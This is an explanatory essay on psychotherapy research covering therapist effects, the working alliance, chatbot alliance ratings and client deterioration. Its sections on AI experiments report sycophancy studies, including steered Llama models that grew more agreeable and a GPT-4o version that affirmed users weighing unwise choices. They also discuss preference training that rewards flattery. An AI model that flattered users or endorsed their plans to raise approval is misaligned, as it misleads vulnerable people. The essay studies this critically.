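Estimates of the therapist effect also depend on the statistical model. Ali and colleagues, in *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions*, put the effect in brief, low-intensity help at 0% to 1.3%. Johns and colleagues note that another study of a very similar service, using the same questionnaires, found 6% to 7%. They suspect the difference is largely due to how Ali and colleagues set up their model, which did not adjust for how unwell clients were at the start.

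These problems are a good reason to distrust any single small study, and the 29% in particular, but the therapist effect also appears in the largest samples. Schiefele and colleagues combined eight data sets from three countries, with 48,648 clients and 1,800 therapists. Johns and colleagues give that study's therapist effect as 6.7% overall and between 2.7% and 10.2% in the separate data sets. Saxon and Barkham found 6.6%. All of these data come from routine care, where nobody assigned clients to therapists at random, so unrecorded differences between caseloads may account for some of the effect. A range of perhaps 3% to 8% seems reasonable for ordinary face-to-face therapy.

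### What 5% means for clients

If therapists account for 5% of the variance in outcomes, the standard deviation of their average results is about 0.22 times that of outcomes overall. Therapists one standard deviation above the mean then differ from those one below it by a d of about 0.45. If therapists' averages follow a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom tenth 1.75 below, so the two groups differ by a d of 3.5 × 0.22, or about 0.8.

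The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of therapist effect. All the differences are on the scale of d.

| Therapist effect | Standard deviation of therapists' averages | Median difference between two therapists picked at random | One standard deviation above the mean against one below | Top tenth against bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1.5% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
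| 5% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 1.11 |

If therapists account for 5% of the variance in outcomes, the difference between the top and bottom tenths of therapists is about as large as the average benefit of therapy for depression. If the average therapist's clients gain 0.73 standard deviations, those of the bottom tenth gain about 0.34 and those of the top tenth about 1.12. These figures are rough because the benefit varies widely between studies. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which the benefit had a standard deviation of 0.60 across studies.

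Most clients don't choose between therapists at the extremes. If a client sees whichever of two therapists is free, the expected difference in outcome between the two is about 0.2, roughly the average difference between established therapies. For a typical client, then, the choice of therapist matters about as much as the choice of method, and neither has a very large effect.

In the NHS data, about 64% of clients recovered with the eight above-average therapists and 26% with the ten below-average ones. Saxon and colleagues counted a client as recovered if the PHQ-9 score fell by more than measurement error could explain and ended below 10. Clients improved by an average of 9.9 points with the above-average therapists and 4.2 with the below-average ones, a difference of 5.7. That probably overstates the true difference, because the researchers picked the two groups using the same results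 they then compared, so lucky therapists were more likely to land in the top group and unlucky ones in the bottom. If therapists' effects follow a bell curve with the variance the researchers estimated, the difference between groups of that size would be about 4.6 points, which is still large.

Saxon and Barkham made a similar comparison in numbers of clients. The 19 below-average therapists in their sample had 1,704 clients who started therapy with scores in the clinical range. If those clients had recovered at the same rate as the other therapists' clients, about 265 more would have recovered.

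We can't tell from the 5% figure whether a few therapists are dangerous. If one therapist in a hundred left clients a standard deviation worse off than other therapists did, the therapist effect would rise by only about one percentage point, which could easily be missed given the uncertainty of most estimates. The usual model also assumes that differences between therapists follow a bell curve, so it doesn't separately represent a small group of very harmful therapists. Finding out whether such a group exists requires data on clients who get worse.

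### Severe problems and longer therapy

The earliest evidence on differences between therapists came from very disturbed young people. In 1974 David Ricks compared the adult lives of adolescents treated by two therapists. Four of one therapist's 15 patients later developed schizophrenia, compared with 11 of the other's 13. Johns and colleagues report that the two therapists behaved most differently with the worst cases. The more successful therapist made more effort with these patients and used help from outside the sessions, while the other became depressed and had little energy for them. A study of two therapists and 28 patients proves very little, but much larger studies have since found that severity matters.

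Saxon and Barkham calculated the therapist effect, the share of variation in outcomes due to differences between therapists, at each level of initial distress. It rose from 1% to 2% for the mildest cases to 10% for the most severe. At 10%, average outcomes for the top and bottom tenths of therapists differ by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 at 1%. Patients with more severe distress generally had worse outcomes, but severity made less difference with some of the most effective therapists and more with some of the least effective.

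If AI helpers follow the same pattern, a trial with mildly distressed volunteers would understate how much the helpers differ for the people who need help most. Data about therapists can't show whether AI helpers follow it, but the possibility is a reason to include severe cases when comparing them.

The therapist effect also grows with the length of therapy. Saxon and colleagues put it at 2% for clients who had two sessions and around 40% for those who had 20. Few clients stayed that long, so the second figure is very uncertain, but the trend was clear well before 20 sessions. The above-average therapists' recovery rate was more than twice that of the below-average ones among clients who had eight sessions, and three times as high among those who had twelve.

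The trend may mean that a good therapist has more effect the longer a client stays, but it may also partly be another effect of severity. Clients were not randomly assigned a number of sessions. Therapists in this service had to agree extra sessions with a supervisor, so clients who stayed longer may have had more complicated problems.

### What predicts a therapist's results

Therapists do not seem to get better results with experience. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) followed 170 therapists and 6,591 clients and found that therapists' results got slightly worse over time. Heinrich and colleagues put that decline at 0.20 standardised units for every 100 clients treated, and cite another study, of 241 therapists, in which it was 0.03. In their own online programme, where some therapists guided nearly 300 people, results did not change in one trial and declined slightly in another.

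Other therapist characteristics are not much more informative. Petter and colleagues tested age, gender, training in medicine or psychology, months of experience, earlier cases with the same treatment, and attitude towards that treatment. None explained a notable part of the differences between therapists, but those differences were small, with an estimated therapist effect of 1.1%.

Tests of what therapists do have been more successful at predicting client outcomes. Anderson and colleagues (2009) showed 25 therapists video clips of difficult moments with clients, such as hostility or withdrawal, and asked them to respond as if they were in the room. Raters scored the responses for qualities such as warmth, empathy and persuasiveness. Therapists who scored higher had clients who improved more, while therapists' ratings of their own social skills did not predict outcomes. The test may predict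 outcomes better than self-ratings because therapists have to respond under pressure.

Several smaller findings are consistent with this. Johns and colleagues describe a study of veterans' care in which supervisors said that the more effective therapists had a flexible interpersonal style, built strong alliances and dealt well with clients' avoidance. In another study, of 17 therapists, the best predictor of therapists' effectiveness was the time they spent deliberately practising their skills. The samples are small, and supervisors' impressions may reflect results they already knew about, so these findings don't establish what makes a good therapist.

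A therapist's skill may also depend partly on the method. Coyne, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy*, looked at 30 therapists who had each delivered both CBT and psychodynamic therapy in depression trials, with 492 clients in total. Differences between therapists accounted for 4.8% of the variance in outcomes. The two methods worked about equally well on average, with a difference of 0.08, but 14 of the 30 therapists did better with one method by at least 0.2, 11 of them with CBT. The largest difference was 0.65.

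These estimates rest on about eight clients per therapist for each method. The trials assigned clients to a method at random but not to a therapist, so some therapists may have had easier clients in one method than in the other. Three of the five trials also came from the same research team. If the finding holds up, some therapists do better with one therapy than the other, even though the average difference between the two is near zero, and a client could do worse if their therapist switched methods.

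## The working alliance with a therapist and with an AI helper

Some therapists may get better results than others because they build better relationships with their clients. Researchers study this relationship as the working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks. The alliance is among the most heavily studied common factors, so step 4 of the argument, that a machine can supply those factors, depends a good deal on whether people can form an alliance with a machine. Users give chatbots respectable alliance ratings, but these ratings are weak evidence that a chatbot helps people and almost no evidence about whether it is safe.

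### What the alliance is and how researchers measure it

The idea of a working alliance comes from psychoanalysis. Freud remarked that even his most brilliant results could vanish if something upset his personal relation with the patient. In the 1970s Edward Bordin reworked the idea to fit any therapy (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018, *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*). His version consists of agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond between client and therapist. If a client has panic attacks on trains, the two might agree that the goal is to commute again, not to get rid of all anxiety, and that the task is to practise with short journeys. The bond is the trust that enables the client to board the first train.

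A client can therefore like a therapist very much and still have a poor alliance, for instance if the client wants to save a marriage and the therapist keeps working on assertiveness. The alliance is how well the two work together, whatever they are doing, rather than something the therapist does in addition to using a technique, so a well-chosen technique can strengthen it. This makes it hard to divide therapy neatly into common factors and specific ingredients, as attempted in step 3.

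The most widely used measure is the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), a 36-item questionnaire covering Bordin's three parts. A 12-item version, the WAI-SR, uses a scale from 1 to 5. One bond item is "My therapist and I respect each other". Clients usually fill in the questionnaire, but therapists and outside observers can too, and the different raters often disagree. *Accuracy of therapist perceptions of patients alliance* cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which therapists' and clients' ratings correlated at only 0.36. Therapists tended to underestimate how highly their clients rated the alliance.

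Alliance researchers do not fully agree on what they are measuring. Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 alliance measures, and even the best-established ones share less than half their variance.

### The link with outcome

Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 clients. The correlation between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy was 0.278, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.256 to 0.299. Squaring a correlation gives the variance explained:

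0.278² = 0.077, or about 8%

A client whose alliance rating is one standard deviation above average can expect an outcome about 0.28 standard deviations better than average. The correlation between alliance and outcome hardly depended on the type of therapy, the country or who did the rating, and only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation. In 23 studies of therapy over the internet, the correlation was 0.275.

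This 8% is larger than the therapist effect of about 5%, but the two overlap and should not be added. Some therapists may get better results partly because they build better alliances.

### Does a good alliance cause improvement?

Most studies measure the alliance once, fairly early in therapy, when some clients already feel better, so their improvement may have raised their ratings of the alliance. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, a meta-analysis of individual clients' records, found that the two influenced each other during the early sessions, with a better alliance preceding milder symptoms and vice versa.

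Clients who are easier to help may both get on better with their therapists and recover faster. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, examined this in 60 samples with 6,061 participants. The correlation between alliance and outcome largely remained after adjustment for the client characteristics measured at the start and for other measured aspects of the therapy.

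Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007), in *Untangling the Alliance–Outcome Correlation*, asked whose contribution to the alliance matters. In a hypothetical example, two therapists have three clients each. The first therapist's clients rate the alliance 3, 3.5 and 4, and each improves by 8 points. The second therapist's clients rate it 4, 4.5 and 5, and each improves by 12. Across all six clients, alliance and improvement correlate at 0.77, but this correlation comes entirely from the difference between the therapists, because clients of the same therapist improve equally whatever rating they give.

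Baldwin and colleagues studied 331 clients of 80 therapists at American university counselling centres. Clients rated the alliance before their fourth session. Clients of therapists with higher average ratings improved more, after adjustment for their initial distress. But among clients of the same therapist, those who gave higher ratings did no better than those who gave lower ones.

That result counts against the idea that early improvement fully explains the link between alliance and outcome. If feeling better led clients to rate the alliance more highly, then among each therapist's clients, those who improved most should also have given the highest ratings. But the result doesn't prove that the alliance causes improvement. Therapists who build good alliances may also be more skilled in other ways, and the centres did not assign clients to them at random. Each therapist had only about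 four clients, so the therapists' averages were imprecise, and the study could have missed a small correlation among clients of the same therapist.

Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, tested the idea on 152 studies. If one therapist treats everyone in a study, only differences among that therapist's clients can produce a correlation between alliance and outcome, whereas differences between therapists also contribute if every client has a different one. They found that the number of clients per therapist predicted the size of the correlation, even after they allowed for who did the rating and how the study was designed. They describe earlier findings on the question as somewhat mixed.

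Therapists probably contribute something through the alliance, but less than the full 8%. No study has established how much less, partly because researchers can't easily randomly assign clients to a good or bad relationship. They can do this with AI helpers, because changing a program's manner takes only new instructions or a small change inside the model.

### Ruptures and repair

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes what therapists call ruptures in the alliance as moments of tension or misunderstanding that can derail treatment or, if the therapist handles them properly, become opportunities for growth.

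Flückiger and colleagues (2018) include a conversation that shows mild friction of this kind. A man in CBT for constant worrying has been keeping a diary of his thoughts. In the fifth session he calls it "damned silly stuff" and asks whether the therapist isn't going to tell him what to do. The therapist asks whether the diary seemed silly or the thoughts in it, without defending the diary or dropping it. This leads him to talk about the wilder person he was before he married. He is afraid of what an honest look at that side of himself might do to his settled life, and unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife.

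An AI helper could have avoided the friction by agreeing that diaries are tedious and suggesting something else. The man would probably have been satisfied, and he might never have mentioned his fear. So a record without ruptures can mean that the helper is very good or that it never asks anything difficult.

*MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for language models in longer mental health conversations, scores how well a system maintains the alliance from 1 to 6. A system gets the lowest score if it ignores signs of a rupture, dismisses feedback or fosters dependency. To get the highest, it must notice and repair ruptures, keep a consistent stance and guard against dependency. This is a stricter standard than user approval, because a user who is becoming dependent may have no complaints.

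### Alliance ratings for chatbots

On average, users rate their working alliance with chatbots somewhat above the midpoint of the scale, often within days. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), some of whom worked for Wysa, surveyed 1,205 Wysa users who had screened positive for anxiety or depression in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* gives an average rating of about 3.6 for Therabot, whose trial also reported large improvements in depression.

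The Woebot ratings come from *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial that gave 160 American adults one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks in late 2023. One version followed fixed rules, while the other used a language model for parts of the conversation, with filters that checked what users wrote and what the model produced.

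| Chatbot | When users gave the rating | Average on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wysa | within five days of installing it | 3.64 overall, 3.98 for bond |
| Therabot | during its trial | about 3.6 overall |
| Woebot, rule-based | day 3, then two weeks | 3.6, then 3.9 for bond |
| Woebot, generative | day 3, then two weeks | 3.8, then 3.9 for bond |

With about 80 people in each group, chance could easily produce the gap of 0.2 on day 3, and the researchers did not design the trial to detect such differences. Users told the generative version that it had understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based one, but the bond ratings ended up the same. Either being understood contributes little to the bond people report with a chatbot, or the questionnaire is not sensitive enough to detect its effect. Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed all fifteen authors,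 and the trial had no group that saw a therapist.

People who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it, so later ratings come disproportionately from users who like it. Only 226 of the 1,205 Wysa users gave a second rating three days after the first.

### Whether the questions mean the same thing for a program

Researchers usually adapt an alliance questionnaire by replacing "my therapist" with the name of the program. The bond items in *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, a study of a chatbot called Roby, included "I feel that Roby appreciates me". It isn't clear how someone who knows that Roby is software should answer. Two users with the same experience might answer differently, one agreeing because Roby's messages are appreciative and the other disagreeing because a program cannot appreciate anybody.

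Some adapted items make even less sense. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* gives the example of "the program seems bored or impatient with me". A client's answer to the original item is informative because therapists do get bored. Presumably nearly everyone will disagree with the adapted item, so the program gets credit for patience that takes no effort. The researchers kept only the four of their questionnaire's twelve items that experts and users had judged relevant to an online program.

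The Polish chatbot Fido leaves goals and tasks to the user, so its developers considered the alliance items on them less relevant and also reported the bond items separately, according to *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*. But a bond without agreement on goals and tasks is closer to liking than to Bordin's alliance. The study of Ash measured the alliance with a single question about whether Ash and the user were working towards agreed goals, which leaves out the bond.

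Akbarzadeh and Akbarzadeh (2026) review this problem in chatbot research systematically in *Beyond Alliance Scores*. They use the term "construct transport" for taking a concept, such as the alliance, from one setting and applying it in another.

Alliance ratings predict improvement in therapy, and testing whether they also do so with technology is one way to check that they are still meaningful. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* describes a study of an online programme, added to usual care, in which people with higher alliance ratings after three weeks had a larger fall in symptoms, even after adjustment for early improvement. Two studies of therapy that combined a therapist with technology had conflicting results. In one, clients' ratings halfway through predicted outcome in ordinary therapy but not in the combined kind, and the other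 had the opposite result.

A high rating may also reflect heavy use. In a survey of people who use chatbots for mental health support (*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*), users with a stronger "digital working alliance" used chatbots more often, with a correlation of 0.26. They may use them more because the chatbots help, or they may be coming to rely on them, and the rating does not distinguish between the two.

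### An experiment with relationship-seeking AI

Two large experiments randomly varied an AI's manner and followed people for weeks. Neither used the WAI, but both measured things close to the bond, such as feeling understood.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, expresses emotions, talks about itself and shows a personal interest in the user. They made five versions of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed in how much they did this. The method works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. From thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, the researchers trained a vector v that makes warm replies more likely when added to the activations:

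new activations = original activations + λ × v

The model was warmest at λ = 1, was cold and formal at λ = −1, and behaved as usual at λ = 0. Users could not easily talk it out of its assigned manner, though they often can when a model has only written instructions.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, who talked to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotions and personal lives, and the other half debated government policy. Half had a version that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

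On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the distant ones, but no more helpful. The lead in engagement shrank from 11 points at the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people came to find the distant versions more engaging. Moderate warmth, at λ = 0.5, did best. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to about λ = 0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year.

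After a month, the relationship-seeking and distant versions had left people's emotional health equal. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing before and after the month, and the difference between the versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This interval is narrow enough to rule out any average benefit worth having. Relationship-seeking AI did improve people's mood slightly just after a conversation, but this effect also shrank over the month.

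People who talked about their emotions ended the month slightly worse off than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were about as well off as people who had only one session, while the policy group was better off than the one-session group. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm, although the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies.

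Attachment developed differently from liking. Over the month, people grew sadder about each week's conversations ending, especially with relationship-seeking versions, even as they felt less understood. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, roughly one more showed this pattern. Among those who also discussed emotional matters, it was one more for every 11.

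"Dependency" may be too strong a word. The measure of wanting was a single question about sadness, and the rise came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Clients are also often sad when a good therapy ends. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that research has not shown people's bonds with chatbots to be true attachment or a distinct addiction. The finding on wellbeing doesn't depend on whether people became dependent, but it is limited because the participants were members of the general public and the model had no training in therapy. A good purpose-built helper might do more for people who are depressed, but its warmth alone would be no reason to expect that.

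### An experiment with sycophantic AI

The steering that made Llama warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users whether or not they were right. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% with strong steering towards coldness to 89% with strong steering towards warmth, though both settings were more extreme than any in the month-long trial.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, varied how much an AI agreed with users while keeping the instructions on tone the same. They recruited 1,400 American adults and analyzed data from 1,364. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, each group with a different version of GPT-4o. One version affirmed the user's views, another presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a third questioned the user's reasoning.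 A fourth group had no AI conversations. The researchers chose topics on which agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood than users of the neutral version, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. The feeling of being understood increased over the three weeks, unlike in the study by Kirk and colleagues. By the end, users of the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a difference of 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral version. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

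Compared with the neutral version, sycophantic AI did not measurably make people feel better understood by others (d = −0.08) or more willing to admit they might be wrong (d = 0.01), and it did not improve their emotional wellbeing. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), though they spent just as much time with other people. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the difference is small, so the finding needs replicating before anyone relies much on it.

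In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. About 55% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, and they were more likely than people who chose the challenging version to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

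### What a high rating is worth as evidence

In both experiments, changing the AI's manner raised people's opinion of it without improving their wellbeing. Users' judgement of how much an AI helps them is not a safe substitute for measuring wellbeing either, because agreement raised that judgement in the American study, although warmth had no effect on it in the British one.

Ratings are informative about therapists but not about AI helpers, probably because the two come to earn them in different ways. Few therapists learn their trade by trying thousands of replies and keeping the ones clients rate highest. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically do train models on people's preferences, collected in single conversations, when a warm manner appeals most. This training rewards anything that raises approval, including flattery, so a high rating may show only that the training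 worked. The correlation of 0.278 comes from research on therapists, and there is no good reason to assume it holds for a system trained this way.

A low rating is more useful than a high one, because people who find a helper cold or confusing will probably leave before it can help them. Ratings of agreement on goals and tasks might be harder to inflate than ratings of the bond, though neither experiment tested this. A high rating would count as evidence of benefit only if researchers showed that AI systems with higher ratings go on to produce more improvement in people who came for help, as Baldwin and colleagues showed for therapists.

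A high average rating is almost worthless as evidence of safety. A few people who come to harm barely change the average, and some of them may even raise it. In the American experiment, users were often considering something unwise, and those whose AI agreed with them were more pleased with the conversation and readier to go ahead with it.

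## Clients who get worse

Averages hide a few bad outcomes, so researchers count them separately. They usually count deterioration, which means that a client's score worsened between the start and end of help, whatever the cause. Most estimates for psychotherapy fall between 1% and 10% of clients. In trials, people in therapy deteriorate less often than people without it, but therapy could still be harming some clients.

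### How large a change counts

Questionnaire scores vary even when nothing has changed. Someone whose depression is exactly as bad as last week might score 12 on the PHQ-9 one Monday and 14 the next, because the answers are rough judgements. Most researchers therefore look for reliable change, a change too large to put down to measurement error. Bloch-Elkouby, Eubanks and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*, use the standard method, which Jacobson and Truax published in 1991. It sets the threshold at

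1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − r))

SD is the standard deviation of clients' scores at the start. The questionnaire's reliability, r, is the correlation between people's scores when they fill it in twice within a short time. If r were 1, there would be no measurement error and any change would count. The 2 accounts for error in both the first and last scores. With the multiplier 1.96, a client who hasn't changed has a 5% chance of seeming to have changed, and so a 2.5% chance of seeming to have got worse.

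In trials of internet programmes for depression, the PHQ-9 had a standard deviation of 5.4 and a reliability of 0.84. The threshold is then

1.96 × 5.4 × √(2 × 0.16) = 6.0 points

A client whose score rises from 12 to 19 has reliably deteriorated. A rise from 12 to 17 is too small to count, although it may feel like a serious setback. The scale stops at 27, so a client who starts at 22 or above cannot meet the threshold, and researchers who use it will miss any worsening among the most depressed clients.

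Many real changes also fall short of the threshold, as McAleavey (2022) points out in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*. In a meta-analysis of therapy for depressed young people, 54% reliably improved and 6% reliably deteriorated. McAleavey worked backwards from those two percentages. If changes in score follow a bell curve, the average improvement must be 2.23 and the standard deviation 2.70, in units where measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. Taking out the error leaves a standard deviation of

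√(2.70² − 1²) ≈ 2.5

If the changes in depression follow a bell curve with that average and spread, about 19% of young people were more depressed after therapy than before it, compared with 36% in the control groups. The 19% includes people who got only slightly worse, and it depends heavily on the bell curve being the right shape. But it suggests that the usual figure of 5% to 10% leaves out many people.

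### Deterioration, harm, side effects and failure to improve

Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues follow Wampold and Imel in reserving "harm" for deterioration that the treatment causes. A client who loses her job during therapy and becomes more depressed has deteriorated, but the therapy may not have caused it. The therapy may even have helped, if she would have been worse off without it.

A treatment can also harm a client whose symptoms improve. Depression often lifts by itself, so poor therapy might leave a client half recovered when he would otherwise have recovered completely. His questionnaires would show only the improvement, because they can't measure how he would have done without that therapy.

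Side effects are unwanted effects of help that may accompany a good result. For example, talking about a trauma can bring on a week of nightmares in a therapy that ends well. Researchers often find out about side effects by asking clients, who can report things no symptom scale covers but can also be wrong about causes. In a survey of more than 14,000 patients of NHS psychological services, just over 5% reported lasting bad effects of treatment, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*.

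Many more patients fail to improve than deteriorate. About 35% to 40% of patients in trials get no benefit, which can harm them if it keeps them from looking for something better. *Divergent Outcomes in Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy and Pharmacotherapy for Adult Depression*, which pooled 16 trials with 1,700 patients, found that 4% to 5% still had severe symptoms at the end of treatment, while 1% reliably deteriorated. People who began with milder symptoms were more likely to deteriorate, while those who began with worse symptoms were more likely to end up severely depressed. Counting only deterioration would therefore miss many of the people in most danger.

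Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues describe a client who is hard to place in these categories. L., a 60-year-old computer technician who had wanted to be an artist, had 30 sessions of CBT for long-standing unhappiness and self-criticism. By the end he had reliably deteriorated on two questionnaires, one about symptoms and one about problems with other people. Yet the therapist had delivered the treatment skilfully, and after a difficult start the two had formed a strong alliance. L. was very satisfied with the therapy and believed he had got worse because it was ending. If he was right, questionnaires given a few weeks earlier might have shown no deterioration. Some studies have also found that clients who deteriorate are as likely to be satisfied as those who improve.

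### Why the rates differ

Hansen, Lambert and Forman (2002) found that 8.2% of more than 6,000 clients in routine American care reliably deteriorated. Among UK clients who completed therapy, the figure is around 1%. Much of the variation comes from how researchers count, though differences of this size could easily be mistaken for differences in the quality of care.

One reason is that people who leave early are often missing from the data. *Duration of psychological therapy* (Stiles, Barkham and Wheeler, 2015) covered 26,430 UK clients whose therapy had a planned ending. It left out 4,716 others who had filled in a questionnaire but had no planned ending, according to a commentary, *Duration of psychotherapy has little association with outcome*. Therapy may well go badly more often for people who leave early. But if 1% of the included clients got worse, nearly half of the 4,716 would have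 had to get worse to bring the overall rate up to 8%. Early leavers probably explain only part of the gap, unless many more clients never filled in a final questionnaire.

In a small trial, participants with missing scores can determine the result. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a trial of an online programme in which nobody who finished, in either the programme or the control group, deteriorated. When the researchers counted everyone with missing scores as worse, the deterioration rate rose to 11% (four people) in the programme group and stayed at zero in the control group. All four may have been fine, but without their scores we can't tell.

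The threshold for counting a patient as worse matters at least as much. In the 16 trials of CBT and antidepressants, 5% to 7% of patients got worse by a point or more, but only 1% got reliably worse. An Australian evaluation of 86,121 episodes of care by private psychologists counted a worsening of 0.3 standard deviations as significant and found it in 10% to 20% of episodes. The PHQ-9 threshold of 6 points is about 1.1 standard deviations, nearly four times as large. *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing to the lack* reports that deterioration ranged from zero to 40% across the evaluation's studies, depending on the method.

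In the Australian data, as in the depression trials, the mildest cases deteriorated most often. Someone who starts with a score of 4 on the PHQ-9 has little room to improve and a lot of room to get worse, while people who start with very high scores tend to score lower later even without help. An AI helper whose users are mostly mildly distressed could therefore have a higher deterioration rate than a clinic with very ill patients, even if the AI did its users no harm.

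The deterioration rate also rises with the number of outcomes researchers measure. A client who hasn't changed has a 2.5% chance of seeming to get worse on any one questionnaire. With ten questionnaires whose errors were unrelated, the chance of seeming worse on at least one would be 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Real questionnaires overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but researchers who score many domains will find more deterioration than those who score depression alone. Some of it will be real, since a client's mood can improve while a marriage or a drinking problem gets worse. Of the 72 CBT clients from whom Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues selected L., five reliably deteriorated on at least one measure, but only two of them did so on two measures.

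Chance also affects deterioration rates when groups are small. In *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Web-Based and Mobile Interventions*, a trial with about 90 people in each group, eight people (8.9%) reliably deteriorated on a stress questionnaire with one online programme, compared with one person (1.1%) with another and four in the control group.

### Comparisons with people who got no treatment

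People also get worse without help, so a deterioration rate means little unless we know what the rate would have been without it. Randomised trials can provide that comparison, but few report it. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018), a meta-analysis led by Pim Cuijpers, found that only 6% of trials comparing therapy with a control condition reported deterioration rates. Across the 23 comparisons in those 18 trials, the risk of deterioration with therapy was 0.39 times the risk without it (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.57). For every 20 people who had therapy, one fewer deteriorated. This is strong evidence that therapy protects against deterioration if the trials are typical, but researchers may be more likely to publish deterioration rates that look good.

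Analysts can avoid this problem by collecting the original records and calculating the rates themselves. Ebert, Donkin and colleagues (2016) did this in *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?* for 18 trials of internet programmes in which a therapist or coach supported the participants. Other researchers later did the same for 13 trials of unguided internet CBT, in which people worked through five to eleven online modules without therapeutic support. The table also includes *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, the meta-analysis that McAleavey reworked, which calculated rates for all 38 of its studies.

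| Help for depression | Trials | Reliably worse with help | Reliably worse in control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy for young people | 38 | 6% | 13% |
| Guided internet self-help | 18 | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Unguided internet CBT | 13 | 5.8% | 9.1% |

The unguided programmes are the closest precedent for AI helpers, because no person is there to notice that a user is getting worse. Critics had worried that users would deteriorate unnoticed and that they might put off getting proper treatment. The trials are fairly reassuring on average. The odds of reliable deterioration were 38% lower with a programme than without one. No measured characteristic of the participants, including how depressed they were at the start, predicted who would deteriorate, and neither did how much of the programme they completed.

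The result for unguided programmes depends on how the dropouts fared. They made up 28% of people given a programme and 22% of the control groups. The analysts estimated the missing scores by assuming that dropouts fared like similar people who stayed. Among people who stayed, 6.1% deteriorated with a programme and 9.1% without. If 9.1% of the control groups' dropouts also deteriorated, the programmes would have no advantage if about 17% of the people who dropped out of them had reliably deteriorated. That is nearly three times the rate among those who stayed, which seems high but not impossible.

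There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to AI helpers. The trials recruited mainly through the community, so patients in clinics may fare differently. The programmes' lessons were also written in advance, so researchers could check everything a user would read. When a system composes its own replies, a good trial result covers only the kinds of conversation that took place during the trial.

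The control groups may also explain some of the apparent protection. Most people in the guided trials' control groups were on a waiting list, and someone who expects treatment in ten weeks may not look for help elsewhere. Comparisons with a placebo pill avoid this problem. In five trials with a placebo group, deterioration rates did not differ significantly between CBT, antidepressants and placebo, though the trials were too small to rule out a difference.

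The protection against deterioration may not last. In the four guided comparisons with follow-up at six months or more, 6.0% of people in the programme groups had reliably deteriorated, compared with 5.3% in the control groups. The estimate is imprecise, and some people on waiting lists may have had the programme by then.

### How a treatment can protect many people and harm a few

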